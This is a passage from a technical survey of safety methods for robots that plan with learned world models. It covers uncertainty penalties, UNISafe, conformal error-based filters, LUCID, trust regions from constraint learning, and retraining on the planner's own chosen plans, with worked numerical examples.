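The shield makes an action with a negative margin less likely but doesn't forbid it. Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and the critics predict costs of 3, 4, 4 and 7. The margin is −2, so the shield multiplies the action's weight by e⁻², or about 0.14. If a collision costs 1, an action predicted to go over budget by one collision keeps 37% of its weight. To rule such actions out, a builder can use the paper's hard version, which removes every candidate with a negative margin. If none remain, it picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost.

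Each training target for the critics also uses the higher of two cost estimates, which counteracts the underestimation that comes from choosing actions with low estimated cost. The algorithm draws the two critics at random with replacement, so a quarter of the time it draws the same critic twice and the target gets no such correction.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the best margin available at the next step is at least the chosen action's current margin minus two errors. One is the amount by which the critic's estimate falls short of the cost just received plus the predicted future cost. The other comes from mispredicting the next latent state. This doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays safe, because the shield can still choose an action with a negative margin.

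The researchers tested the shield on 100 new tasks in each of five environments, using an existing safe agent as the starting point. In a dark-room navigation task, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. With a simulated running robot, it cut the cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but also reduced the return by 39%. In two other navigation tasks, it raised the cost in the earliest episodes and lowered it afterwards, which is a poor trade where the first attempt can cause serious harm. When they varied the budget, most violations occurred at budgets near zero.

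### Keeping enough budget for a fallback

With a weight of 6, the planner in the two-plan example has nothing left to do. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid this by starting with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, switches to this *prior policy* when the budget gets tight. At step t, it takes the learning policy's action only if

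cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < budget.

Q(s, a) is the predicted cost of taking the action now and then following the prior policy, plus a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty at every step. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 1, the robot has used 0.4, and Q consists of a predicted cost of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.3. The total is 0.9, which is within the budget, so the robot takes the action. With a penalty of 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and the prior policy would take over. The robot therefore always keeps enough budget to finish under the prior policy.

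SOOPER trains the learning policy on imagined rollouts that end where the prior policy would take over. There, the learning policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would go on to earn, so it benefits from avoiding the switch if it can do better. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so uncertainty raises predicted reward as well as predicted cost. The policy explores unfamiliar states while it stays within the budget, and the new data reduce the uncertainty there.

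Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average total cost stays within the budget in every training episode. An individual run can still exceed it. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The prior policy is safe under every model that fits the initial knowledge.
- The environment's dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast they change, and its noise is normally distributed.
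- The real next state is always within β standard deviations of the model's prediction, for every state and action.

The theoretical weight λ is again very large. With 17 state dimensions, a discount of 0.99, a noise level of 0.1, β = 2 and a cost limit of 1 per step, it is about 10,000, so an uncertainty of just 0.0001 would add 1 to the cost of a step. The practical version measures uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble's predictions, which doesn't guarantee that the third assumption holds.

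SOOPER stayed within its cost limits throughout learning in five simulated tasks where the prior policy had trained on the wrong dynamics, and in a balancing task with camera images. On a remote-controlled race car driving past three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit, across five repetitions. These results show that an ensemble can be reliable enough when the agent starts from a safe policy and retrains on the data it collects. They provide less evidence about a model that is trained once and then searched heavily by a planner.

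### When all the models make the same mistake

All methods that use an uncertainty penalty assume that uncertainty is high wherever the model greatly underestimates cost. Disagreement in an ensemble reveals only errors that differ between its members. If all the members learned from the same misleading data, they can make the same error.

Suppose five models predict costs of 0.27, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.33 for plan B, whose real cost is 1.7. The average prediction is still 0.3, but the standard deviation is only 0.02, so B now looks less uncertain than A. Taking the highest of the five predictions gives 0.33, which is barely closer to the real cost than the average.

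| Weight κ | Plans accepted | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | A and B | B |
| Above 5, up to 35 | B only | B |
| Above 35 | None | None |

Raising the weight κ makes the planner reject the safe plan, A, long before the unsafe plan, B, and no weight makes it choose A. CAP's feedback rule doesn't help if the model stays fixed. With α = 0.5, each run of B adds 0.35 to κ, so the planner rejects A after 15 runs but keeps choosing B for about 85 more. Retraining on the first few runs could correct the error, but by then the robot has gone over budget.

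Extra critics have the same limit as the redundant safety checks described earlier. If glare makes all four critics underestimate a hazard, the highest estimate is still too low.

The evidence that uncertainty tracks error is mixed. Ensemble disagreement gave almost no warning in the driving task described earlier, and measures of unfamiliarity did little better in Tian and colleagues' tests. In the task where their model underestimated every movement by half, an ensemble trained on the same recordings would probably have learned the same error. In a discounted version of a check by Kwon and colleagues, the highest of their four estimates was at least as high as the next cost plus the predicted future cost in about 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the environment.

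An engineer can test the assumption directly by executing plans in a simulator and calculating, for each one,

required weight = (real cost − predicted cost) / uncertainty.

This is the smallest κ for which the penalty covers the model's error. For plan B, κ must be about 1.2 when the uncertainty is at its original value of 1.2, and 70 when the models share the mistake. If a few plans need a far larger κ than the rest, raising κ to cover them would make the planner reject many safe plans, so the uncertainty estimate needs to improve instead. The plans should be ones the planner chose after a full search, as in the search-budget test.

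It also helps to test the penalty by removing all recordings of one known hazard, retraining the ensemble, and planning routes through that hazard. If the ensemble's uncertainty stays low on those routes, the penalty probably won't protect the robot from other hazards missing from its data.

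## Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

With a penalty on predicted cost, a planner can still accept an uncertain step if the rest of the plan has a low enough predicted cost. A stricter form of pessimistic labelling treats every highly uncertain step as a failure, so any plan that contains one counts as unsafe, however high its reward. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* applies this rule to the latent safety filter described earlier and calls the result UNISafe. UNISafe trains its safety value and fallback policy to avoid both the failures that the classifier detects and the situations that the world model has too little data to predict.

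### The imagined escape

The paper's motivating example is the simulated car described earlier, which the world model moves straight out of a danger zone missing from its training data. The only error is this predicted jump, since the car's new position is ordinary and the classifier correctly labels it safe.

A detector that checks only the predicted state tends to miss this error. UNISafe therefore measures the uncertainty of the transition, using the chosen action and the latent state before the step. The model has no data on a car inside the danger zone, so the transition is unfamiliar even though its predicted outcome looks normal.

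The researchers compared the two approaches in a simpler task, where the car had to stay within 0.6 metres of a centre line and none of the 1,000 training trajectories had crossed that limit. They used density estimators, networks that estimate how common an input is in the training data. The resulting filter accepted 44% of unsafe states when the estimator's input was only the latent state, and 12% when the input also included the action.

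### Separating ignorance from randomness

UNISafe measures uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot-arm tasks. Each network predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The world model stays fixed while the networks train. An ensemble built into the world model gave less reliable uncertainty estimates, partly because the latent states kept changing during training.

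A wide prediction doesn't always mean that data are missing, because some outcomes are simply random. To isolate epistemic uncertainty, UNISafe uses the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is the Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The average distribution is spread out if the networks predict randomness or if their predictions differ. Subtracting the spread of each network's own prediction leaves the part that comes from differences between the predictions.

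Suppose two networks each predict a single number, with means 2 apart and the same standard deviation σ. The paper's formula then reduces to u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). With σ = 5, u is only 0.02, because a gap of 2 is small compared with the noise both networks predict. With σ = 1 it is 0.38, and with σ = 0.2 it is 0.69, the maximum for two networks. The variance of the two means is the same in all three cases.

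### One margin for both kinds of failure

UNISafe combines the classifier's margin ℓ(z) with the uncertainty u of the step that led to z:

combined margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ε is the highest uncertainty the filter allows, and κ is a positive scaling constant. Suppose κ and ε are both 1, the car's imagined escape has an uncertainty of 1.5, and the classifier gives the predicted position a margin of 0.9. The combined margin is the smaller of 0.9 and −0.5, so the escape counts as a failure. The next few steps may be ordinary driving with a margin of 0.8, but the safety value depends on the worst margin, so these later steps no longer cancel the failure.

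The algorithm then learns the safety value and the fallback policy from imagined rollouts as before, but uses this margin instead of the classifier's. The fallback policy therefore learns to prefer escapes that the model has data for. At run time, the filter replaces an action if its uncertainty exceeds ε or if the safety value of the predicted next state is too low.

If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for human help. In a demonstration with a tower of blocks, the filter kept working when the target block changed colour but halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training data. Halting is a reasonable last resort for an arm above a table, but it could be dangerous for a car in traffic.

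### Calibrating the threshold on whole trajectories

The threshold ε comes from conformal calibration on whole trajectories, each of which gets a single score. For the car, this works as follows:

1. Record 500 trajectories of the same kind as the training data, and compute the uncertainty of every step.
2. For each trajectory, take the 95th percentile of its uncertainties as its score.
3. Set ε to the 476th smallest of the 500 scores, because 0.95 × 501 rounds up to 476.

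For a new trajectory of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps fall within the threshold. Using each trajectory's maximum would cover every step, but one noisy estimate can determine the maximum. In experiments, using the maximum made the threshold too high and let unfamiliar steps through.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar steps. It does not limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none. Mootz and colleagues' calibration does limit missed hazards, but it requires held-out examples of them.

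In the centre-line task, the calibrated filter accepted 5% of unsafe states and refused 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 made it accept 56% of unsafe states, and lowering it by 0.3 made it refuse 15% of safe ones.

### The simulated car

Because the car's exact dynamics are known, the researchers could check the learned safety value at every point on a grid of states. In the centre-line task, UNISafe's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states, was 0.94. An ensemble that used the plain variance of its means reached 0.93, so separating ignorance from randomness made little difference in this task, which has little randomness.

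In another test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed safe and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. UNISafe again had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, against 0.84 for the plain latent filter, and it misclassified 5% of unsafe states as safe, against 30%. From 181 difficult starting points, its fallback policy kept the car safe 82% of the time, while the plain filter's did so 63% of the time. Over all safe starting points, the two were almost equal, at 97% and 98%.

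The advantage depended on how many failures the training data contained.

| Random trajectories added to 1,000 expert ones | Balanced accuracy, plain filter | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 random trajectories, the data covered the hazard well enough that the uncertainty term added nothing. An engineer who can safely stage many failures may not need the term for those hazards.

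In the obstacle task, UNISafe also relied on the car's true position, which a robot with only camera images would not have. A car that avoids the obstacle may leave the area covered by the training data, and the filter would treat this as a failure. The researchers therefore used the true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside that area.

### Block plucking

The larger simulated test used a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe. They then ran a policy trained to do the task from 1,000 random starting conditions and filtered its actions. A run counted as incomplete if it reached the time limit without success or failure.

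| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Incomplete | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
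| UNISafe, largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, density estimator | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

UNISafe cut failures from 30% with the plain filter to 20%, but incomplete runs rose from 1% to 8%. The version that used the variance of the means failed in 18% of runs and left 28% incomplete. With 1,000 runs each, the difference in failures between the two versions could easily be chance, but the difference in incomplete runs is too large for that. Distinguishing uncertainty due to limited data from randomness helped here, unlike in the car task, because contact between blocks is hard to predict precisely even with plenty of data.

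The filter trained only on successes had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, and it failed in 28% of runs. Uncertainty was therefore a poor substitute for labelled failures. UNISafe, which used both, did better.

CQL (conservative Q-learning) and COMBO use the conservative losses described earlier instead of an uncertainty estimate. CQL had a failure rate of 33%. COMBO's was 41%, the same as with no filter, although it intervened in more than half of all steps. According to the UNISafe paper, these losses shift the safety value by an unknown amount, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. The researchers chose a new threshold from calibration data, but this did not correct the ranking of states.

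UNISafe also reduced failures when the actions came from a policy trained to imitate safe demonstrations. That policy failed in 44% of runs without a filter, 51% with the plain filter and 15% with UNISafe, though UNISafe left 28% of runs incomplete. The plain filter may have increased failures because its fallback actions relied on the same wrong predictions.

The researchers also trained a policy with LOMPO, which, like MOPO, reduces the reward when the model is uncertain. The policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced this to 26%, but the share of incomplete runs rose from 1% to 33%. The policy had learned the task poorly, succeeding in only 36% of runs without the filter, so the result is weak evidence against penalties in general, but it does show that a penalty during training doesn't remove the need for a filter.

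### Jenga on a real arm

For the hardware test, a robot arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The researchers recorded 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random motions that didn't touch the tower. They then replayed the actions from 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, with a filter checking each action. The tower collapsed in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the plain filter.

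The plain filter even had a stricter threshold, 0.2 instead of 0.05, because its safety values were too high. But the recordings contained only failed attempts, so this test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a successful one. The tower's layout was also the same throughout.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Measuring uncertainty on the transition works best for a single step. Over a long rollout, it can miss errors. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* with the recurrent world models that UNISafe also uses. They trained the models on four simulated control tasks, ran 50-step imagined rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states, and executed the same actions in the simulator to find the true outcome.

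When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, ensemble disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of ordinary rollouts, while the error in predicted body position kept growing. The rollouts seemed to move towards parts of latent space where the model had plenty of data, whether or not the real system would go there. Predicted rewards were also too high on average. A model that predicted physical states became unstable when started from an unfamiliar state, but its uncertainty was high, which at least gave a warning.

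Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for this drift as qualitative, because it relies partly on two-dimensional projections of the latent space. The mismatch between uncertainty and error is a more direct measurement.

UNISafe has some protection because the worst step in a rollout determines its safety value. If the disagreement exceeds the threshold even once, the rollout still counts as unsafe after it returns to familiar states. But errors can add up undetected if the disagreement stays just below the threshold at every step. New camera images correct the latent state while the robot is moving, so this problem matters most when training the safety value on imagined rollouts or planning many steps ahead.

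### A slippery patch the ensemble cannot see

Cao and Bansal show that an ensemble can fail to detect an error even one step ahead. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car and then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times faster. The car entered the patch at step 10, but UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Maps of the score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the area.

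This is the shared mistake described earlier. More networks would not have helped, because the recordings contained no evidence that the car could move faster.

This test is outside the conditions UNISafe was designed for, since its paper assumes that no unknown disturbances occur during use. Such disturbances do occur on real floors and roads, so a builder still has to plan for them.

ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its safety threshold during use, also failed. It raises the threshold when an action's safety value is higher than the value calculated from the next step. On the slippery patch, its warning score stayed at zero for several steps. Both values it compares came from training in the same wrong world model, so they could match even when both were wrong.

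### Measuring the error directly

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares predictions with what actually happens. At each time step, it does the following:

1. Encode the new observation as a latent state, and measure its distance from the latent state predicted one step earlier. This distance is the prediction error.
2. Use the recent history of errors to choose a radius.
3. Predict the next latent state for the proposed action.
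4. Search all latent states within the radius of that prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. Allow the action only if this lowest value is above the safety threshold.

If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like the plain one. As errors grow, the search covers more states, and the lowest value tends to fall. On the slippery patch, this made the filter intervene early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

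*Adaptive conformal inference*, a method that adjusts a conformal threshold as new results arrive, sets the radius. The radius is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors, apart from a small correction. After each step, αₜ changes by

λ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target miss rate, λ is a step size, and missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. In the robot-arm tests, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

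The radius also has a cap, calibrated on whole trajectories as in UNISafe. Without the cap, a run of misses could make the filter search latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The radius starts at its cap because there is no error history yet.

### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. If the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − α_cal,

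share of steps with an error beyond the radius ≤ α + α_traj + [max(α, 1 − α) + λ]/(Tλ).

Here T is the number of steps, α_traj is the share of steps in a trajectory that may exceed the cap, and α_cal is the share of trajectories that may break that limit. An error can exceed the radius only if it exceeds the adaptive quantile or the cap. Adaptive conformal inference limits how often errors exceed the quantile, even when they are not exchangeable, and the calibration limits how often they exceed the cap. Adding the two limits gives the result.

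With the settings from the hardware test, α_traj and α_cal are both 0.25 and the last term is 17/T. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, the theorem guarantees at least a 75% chance that no more than about 56% of the errors exceed the radius. For runs of 30 steps or fewer, the limit is above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The theorem also doesn't restrict when the misses occur, so they could all come just before a crash. Even an error within the radius doesn't guarantee safety, because the safety value was learned in the wrong model. On the slippery patch, for example, the value is based on the car having more time to turn than it really does. Searching for the lowest value nearby can compensate for this, but it may not compensate enough.

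Filtering can break the exchangeability assumption too. If the calibration trajectories contain no recovery manoeuvres, they are not exchangeable with a trajectory in which the fallback policy takes over. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this and state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee.

### Results with robot arms

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model trained on 3,000 trajectories, of which 1,286 were failures. In normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures, and its success rate was similar to the others'.

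They then disturbed the system by changing the time step of the world model or delaying its camera images by up to four steps. Their filter had the highest success rate under these changes and far fewer failures than the plain filter and ACoFi. UNISafe failed least often, but it frequently stalled. Its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, so the fallback policy repeatedly took control and could not bring the arm back to familiar states. Cao and Bansal suggest the larger variety of images, actions and contacts made disagreement more common than in the car task. Their own filter also left more runs incomplete under these changes, partly because the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

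In the hardware experiment, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and missing the bin counted as a failure. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed recordings that the filters turned into safe outcomes |
|---|---|
| Normal | All four filters rescued many |
| Tomato jerked suddenly out of the dustpan | Their filter and UNISafe rescued many, the plain filter and ACoFi few |
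| Camera images ten steps old | Their filter rescued the most, and the best of the others rescued half as many |

At 15 steps per second, a ten-step delay in the images is about two-thirds of a second. With this delay, UNISafe's networks still agreed with each other, probably because each old image looked normal on its own. The measured prediction error stayed high because the old images didn't match the arm's current actions.

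These comparisons rest on only 20 recordings each, and the replayed actions didn't respond to what the filter had done. This may have helped UNISafe, because it couldn't get stuck as it had in simulation. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was still within the arm's limit of 67 milliseconds.

### Why the correction comes late

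A filter that relies on observed error can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. Suppose a car normally moves 10 cm per step but moves 15 cm on a slippery patch. When the filter checks the first action on the patch, its radius is still based on errors from ordinary driving. The extra 5 cm shows up only in the next observation, after the car has moved.

The radius can take several more steps to catch up. Suppose the filter has recorded 100 small errors, αₜ is 0.2, and the settings match those of the robot-arm tests. The first large error moves the radius from roughly the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors, which is still a small error. If the filter keeps its full history, the radius reaches the size of the new errors only after four misses in a row. With ten past errors instead of 100, one miss would be enough. In the slippery-car test, the car reached the patch after about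 ten steps, so the filter might have responded more slowly after a longer drive.

A delay of a few steps may be harmless if the robot can still brake or pull back, but it is more serious when the first prediction error coincides with the accident. For example, when a robot tilts an opaque bottle of rice, the world model can predict every image correctly until the first grains fall out, so the measured error rises only after the spill has begun.

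The method is also less useful to a planner that compares many plans before acting. Recent errors measure the model's accuracy only in the states the robot has just visited, so the planner can't use them to tell which of 300 candidate plans leads to a part of the environment where the model is wrong.

### Preparing for bad outcomes in advance

Another approach is to consider plausible bad outcomes before any error appears. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) does this with a method called LUCID. Its world model predicts a range of possible next states, because friction or weight may vary in ways the camera cannot show. During training, a second network shifts these predictions towards the lowest safety value, while the fallback policy learns to stay safe despite the shifts.

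The second network must keep the shifted prediction close to the original, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares whole probability distributions. The predicted states must also look familiar. UNISafe counts unfamiliar predictions as failures, whereas LUCID excludes them as unrealistic. Without the familiarity requirement, the second network produced unrealistic failures, and the filter rejected 38% of safe states in one car test and 76% in another.

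Seo and Bajcsy also tried measuring closeness by ordinary distance in latent space, which is how Cao and Bansal's filter defines its radius. This version refused 79% of safe states for a car whose steering randomly reversed, and accepted 25% of unsafe states for a car that random forces pushed off course. LUCID's error rates were between 2% and 7% in both tests. These results are only indirect evidence about Cao and Bansal's filter, which searches around one prediction at run time instead of training against the worst case. But they suggest that two latent states can be close together without being equally plausible outcomes.

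In a simulated task where an arm slid one block onto another, with varying weight and friction, one task policy failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with the plain latent filter. With LUCID, it failed in 19%, and successes rose from 44% to 73%. But the world model was trained on recordings with the same kinds of variation. LUCID protects against a bad outcome only if that outcome is within its range of plausible outcomes. The slippery patch would probably fall outside that range, because the world model in that test had no training data of the car moving at the higher speed.

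## Limiting the search and retraining on the plans it finds

Penalties and uncertainty thresholds change the rule for deciding which plans are safe. Two other defenses leave that rule unchanged. The first limits the search so that the planner never considers plans on which the model or the classifier is likely to be wrong. The second lets the planner find the errors and then corrects them with more training data.

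### Staying close to the data

Operations researchers met the same problem in *constraint learning*, which means fitting a model to data and using it as a constraint in an optimisation problem when nobody can write down the real one. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) applied this to food baskets for the World Food Programme, which had to be cheap, nutritious and palatable. The researchers trained models on about 120,000 baskets whose palatability a simulator had scored from 0 to 1. The optimiser then looked for the cheapest basket with a predicted score of at least 0.5, much as a planner looks for the most rewarding plan labelled safe.

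An optimiser often ends up at the extremes of what its constraints allow, where the model has little data. Maragno and colleagues therefore restricted it to a *trust region*, a set of decisions close enough to the training data for the model to be reliable. Theirs is the *convex hull* of the data, which contains every weighted average of the recorded baskets:

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

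The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in predicted palatability. The chosen baskets come from 100 runs of the optimiser with different costs.

| Model | Held-out baskets | Chosen baskets, no trust region | Chosen baskets, convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

An error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes a prediction almost useless, yet the same trees did well on held-out baskets. The hull removed most of the extra error but raised the average solving time for the boosted trees from half a second to a minute.

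A planner that uses a trust region still needs the safety label. Training data for a safety classifier should include failures, so a plan close to the data may be close to a recorded spill. The trust region only makes the classifier more likely to recognise the spill.

### Better-fitting regions

A convex hull can contain large regions without data. If a robot's recordings show it passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the hull also includes the average of the two paths, which goes through the obstacle. Maragno and colleagues suggest grouping the data into clusters and allowing only solutions inside the hull of at least one cluster. Using 50 clusters raised the average cost of the food baskets by less than 0.25%.

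A hull can also be too strict, because some models predict well slightly beyond their data. Maragno and colleagues therefore also describe an enlarged hull, which accepts any point within a distance ε of the original. In a simplified version of the food problem, the true palatability of the chosen baskets stayed near the required 0.5 for ε up to about 0.25.

*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) uses an *isolation forest* instead. Each tree splits the data at random values until every point is alone. Unusual points tend to be isolated after a few splits, so the method restricts the optimiser to points that take more than a set number of splits in every tree. Unlike a hull, this can exclude sparse areas in the middle of the data.

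They compared several trust regions on 210 problems with known solutions. The first column below shows what share of the gap each region closed between the unrestricted solution and the best possible one.

| Trust region | Gap to the best solution closed | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73% | 82% |
| One-class support vector machine | 62% | 75% |
| Distance to nearest recorded point | 58% | 63% |
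| Convex hull | 44% | 50% |

The training points in this test were centred on the best solution, so staying close to them was an advantage. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the points near the best solution. The isolation forest still gave the best average result in 14 of 21 combinations of problem and model.

These regions check only whether a decision resembles the recorded ones. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) also checks the prediction. Its *extended validity domain* is the convex hull of the recorded decisions paired with their outcomes. Suppose a robot's recordings contain speeds of 1, 2 and 3 with costs of 1, 2 and 5. A speed of 2 is inside the ordinary hull whatever cost the model predicts, but the extended hull includes it only with a cost between 2 and 3, so the optimiser can't use a false prediction of 0.5.

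In one test, Zhu and Burer set the prices of two products under a limit on total demand. Compared with keeping each price within its recorded range, the ordinary hull reduced violations of the limit by 1% and the extended hull by 89%. But the extended hull's revenue was almost 11 times as far from the true optimum. Allowing solutions outside the extended hull by 5% of the width of the search space removed nearly all of the benefit. The method also needs a numerical prediction, so a builder could apply it to a graded safety label but not directly to a yes-or-no one.

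### Refitting the model during the search

*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) moves the trust region as the search proceeds. At each step, the method fits a simple model to the recorded points nearest the current solution, so the model only has to be accurate in the region being searched. It then finds the best solution inside the hull of those points and repeats the process from there.

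They tested this on a problem with 100 noisy data points and a known constraint, whose value must not exceed zero. A single model fitted to all the data led the optimiser to a solution where the constraint's true value was about 32,000. The local models did far better, but they did not make the search safe. In 16 of the 30 steps, the local model had a relative test error below 0.15. Ten of those 16 solutions, including the one from the model with the lowest test error, still broke the true constraint, by between 0.06 and 5.2.

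This is the selection effect on a smaller scale. The optimiser chooses the point where the local model predicts the constraint is only just met, so even a small error in the wrong direction causes a violation. Öztekin and colleagues say that certifying a solution would require an estimate of the model's uncertainty, which they leave to future work.

### Why hulls suit latent states badly

A planner could apply a trust region to the latent state and action at every predicted step. But latent states often have hundreds of dimensions, while the largest problem Shi and colleagues tested had ten. Zhu and Burer cite Balestriero and colleagues (2021), who argue that with 100 or more dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones.

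Suppose a latent state has 500 independent coordinates and the training data contain 1,000 states. A new state from the same source has a 99.8% chance (999/1,001) of falling within the recorded range of any one coordinate, but only a 37% chance of falling within all 500 ranges. The convex hull of the training states is much smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so nearly every ordinary state would fall outside it and be rejected.

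Enlarging the hull until it accepts ordinary states may also make it accept false ones. A weighted average of two latent states need not correspond to any possible scene, and Seo and Bajcsy's results suggest that two latent states can be close together even when one is less plausible than the other.

Zhu and Burer left isolation forests out of a 20-dimensional test because a single experiment could take over 30 minutes. The running time would matter less to a planner that samples its candidates, since it only has to check each one against the trees.

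Even a well-fitted region can miss important errors, because a false prediction can resemble the training data, as most of the bad plans did in Tian and colleagues' tests. Fitting the region to actions as well as latent states should catch more errors, as it did for UNISafe.

### Shorter horizons and discarded rollouts

Planning fewer steps ahead gives errors less time to grow, and the safe-horizon theorem described earlier supports this. Suppose each predicted step adds an error of 1 mm and existing errors grow by 10% per step. The total error is 16 mm after 10 steps and 164 mm after 30.

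However, the planner may then miss a failure that is already unavoidable, as in Nakamura and colleagues' block task, unless it also uses a safety value. That value is usually learned inside the same world model, which brings back some of the long-range error.

Another option is to keep the long horizon but discard imagined rollouts that pass through states where the model is unreliable. The plan's estimated risk then depends on how the planner counts the discarded rollouts. Suppose a world model that samples its predictions generates ten rollouts of one plan. Seven end safely, and three reach states on which the ensemble disagrees. The estimated risk of failure is zero if the planner drops those three and 30% if it counts them as failures. Dropping them can therefore make a plan look safer because the model is unreliable in some of the states the plan may reach.

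Policy training has a similar problem. If the algorithm deletes an unreliable rollout, the policy gets no signal that the actions leading to it were bad. MOReL avoids this by ending such a rollout with a penalty.

### Blocking gradients

Gradient-based planners can reach false states more directly. Agrawal and colleagues compared the predicted and true distances to the goal on 50 PointMaze problems. With gradient-based planning, the predicted distance fell while the true distance did not. With the cross-entropy method, there was practically no gap. But sampling isn't safe in general. Tian and colleagues also found no exploitation by the cross-entropy method on PointMaze, but they found a great deal on Wall.

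Consider a plan with two actions, where z₁ = f(z₀, a₀), z₂ = f(z₁, a₁), and L is the predicted distance from z₂ to the goal. The derivative that the planner uses to adjust the first action is

∂L/∂a₀ = ∂L/∂z₂ · ∂z₂/∂z₁ · ∂z₁/∂a₀.

The middle factor measures how the second prediction responds to small changes in z₁. The planner can use this factor to push z₁ towards a state from which the model wrongly predicts success. A builder can block this route by treating z₁ as a constant when calculating the second step's derivatives.

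The first action then gets no information from the second step, so the objective has to score z₁ directly. Agrawal and colleagues' planner already uses an objective that favours intermediate states close to the goal, although it doesn't block the gradient. But with such an objective, the planner will have difficulty finding routes that first move away from the goal.

The same idea applies to the safety classifier. If a planner subtracts a differentiable danger score from the reward, the score's gradient pushes the plan towards a lower score, whether or not the plan becomes safer. Using the classifier only to accept or reject finished plans removes this gradient from the search. The planner can still choose a plan that the classifier wrongly accepts, but the classifier's gradient no longer steers it towards one. Neither change affects a sampling planner, which uses no gradients.

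### The retraining loop

Limiting the search leaves the errors in place. To remove them, a builder can use the planner to find its own training examples:

1. Run the planner from many starting situations, with the search budget it will have in use, and save the plans it chooses.
2. Find out what each plan really does, in a simulator or on the robot with harmless stand-ins.
3. Add all the outcomes to the training data. Adding only the failures could teach the classifier to refuse anything the planner likes.
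4. Retrain, and repeat from new starting situations.

A builder can use a failed plan to correct either the world model or the classifier. Suppose the world model predicts that tilting a bottle will spill nothing, but the bottle spills. Labeling the predicted state unsafe would give the classifier contradictory examples, because that state looks the same as the one after a harmless tilt. Adding the real transition to the world model's training data is better, provided the observations contain some sign that a spill is coming.

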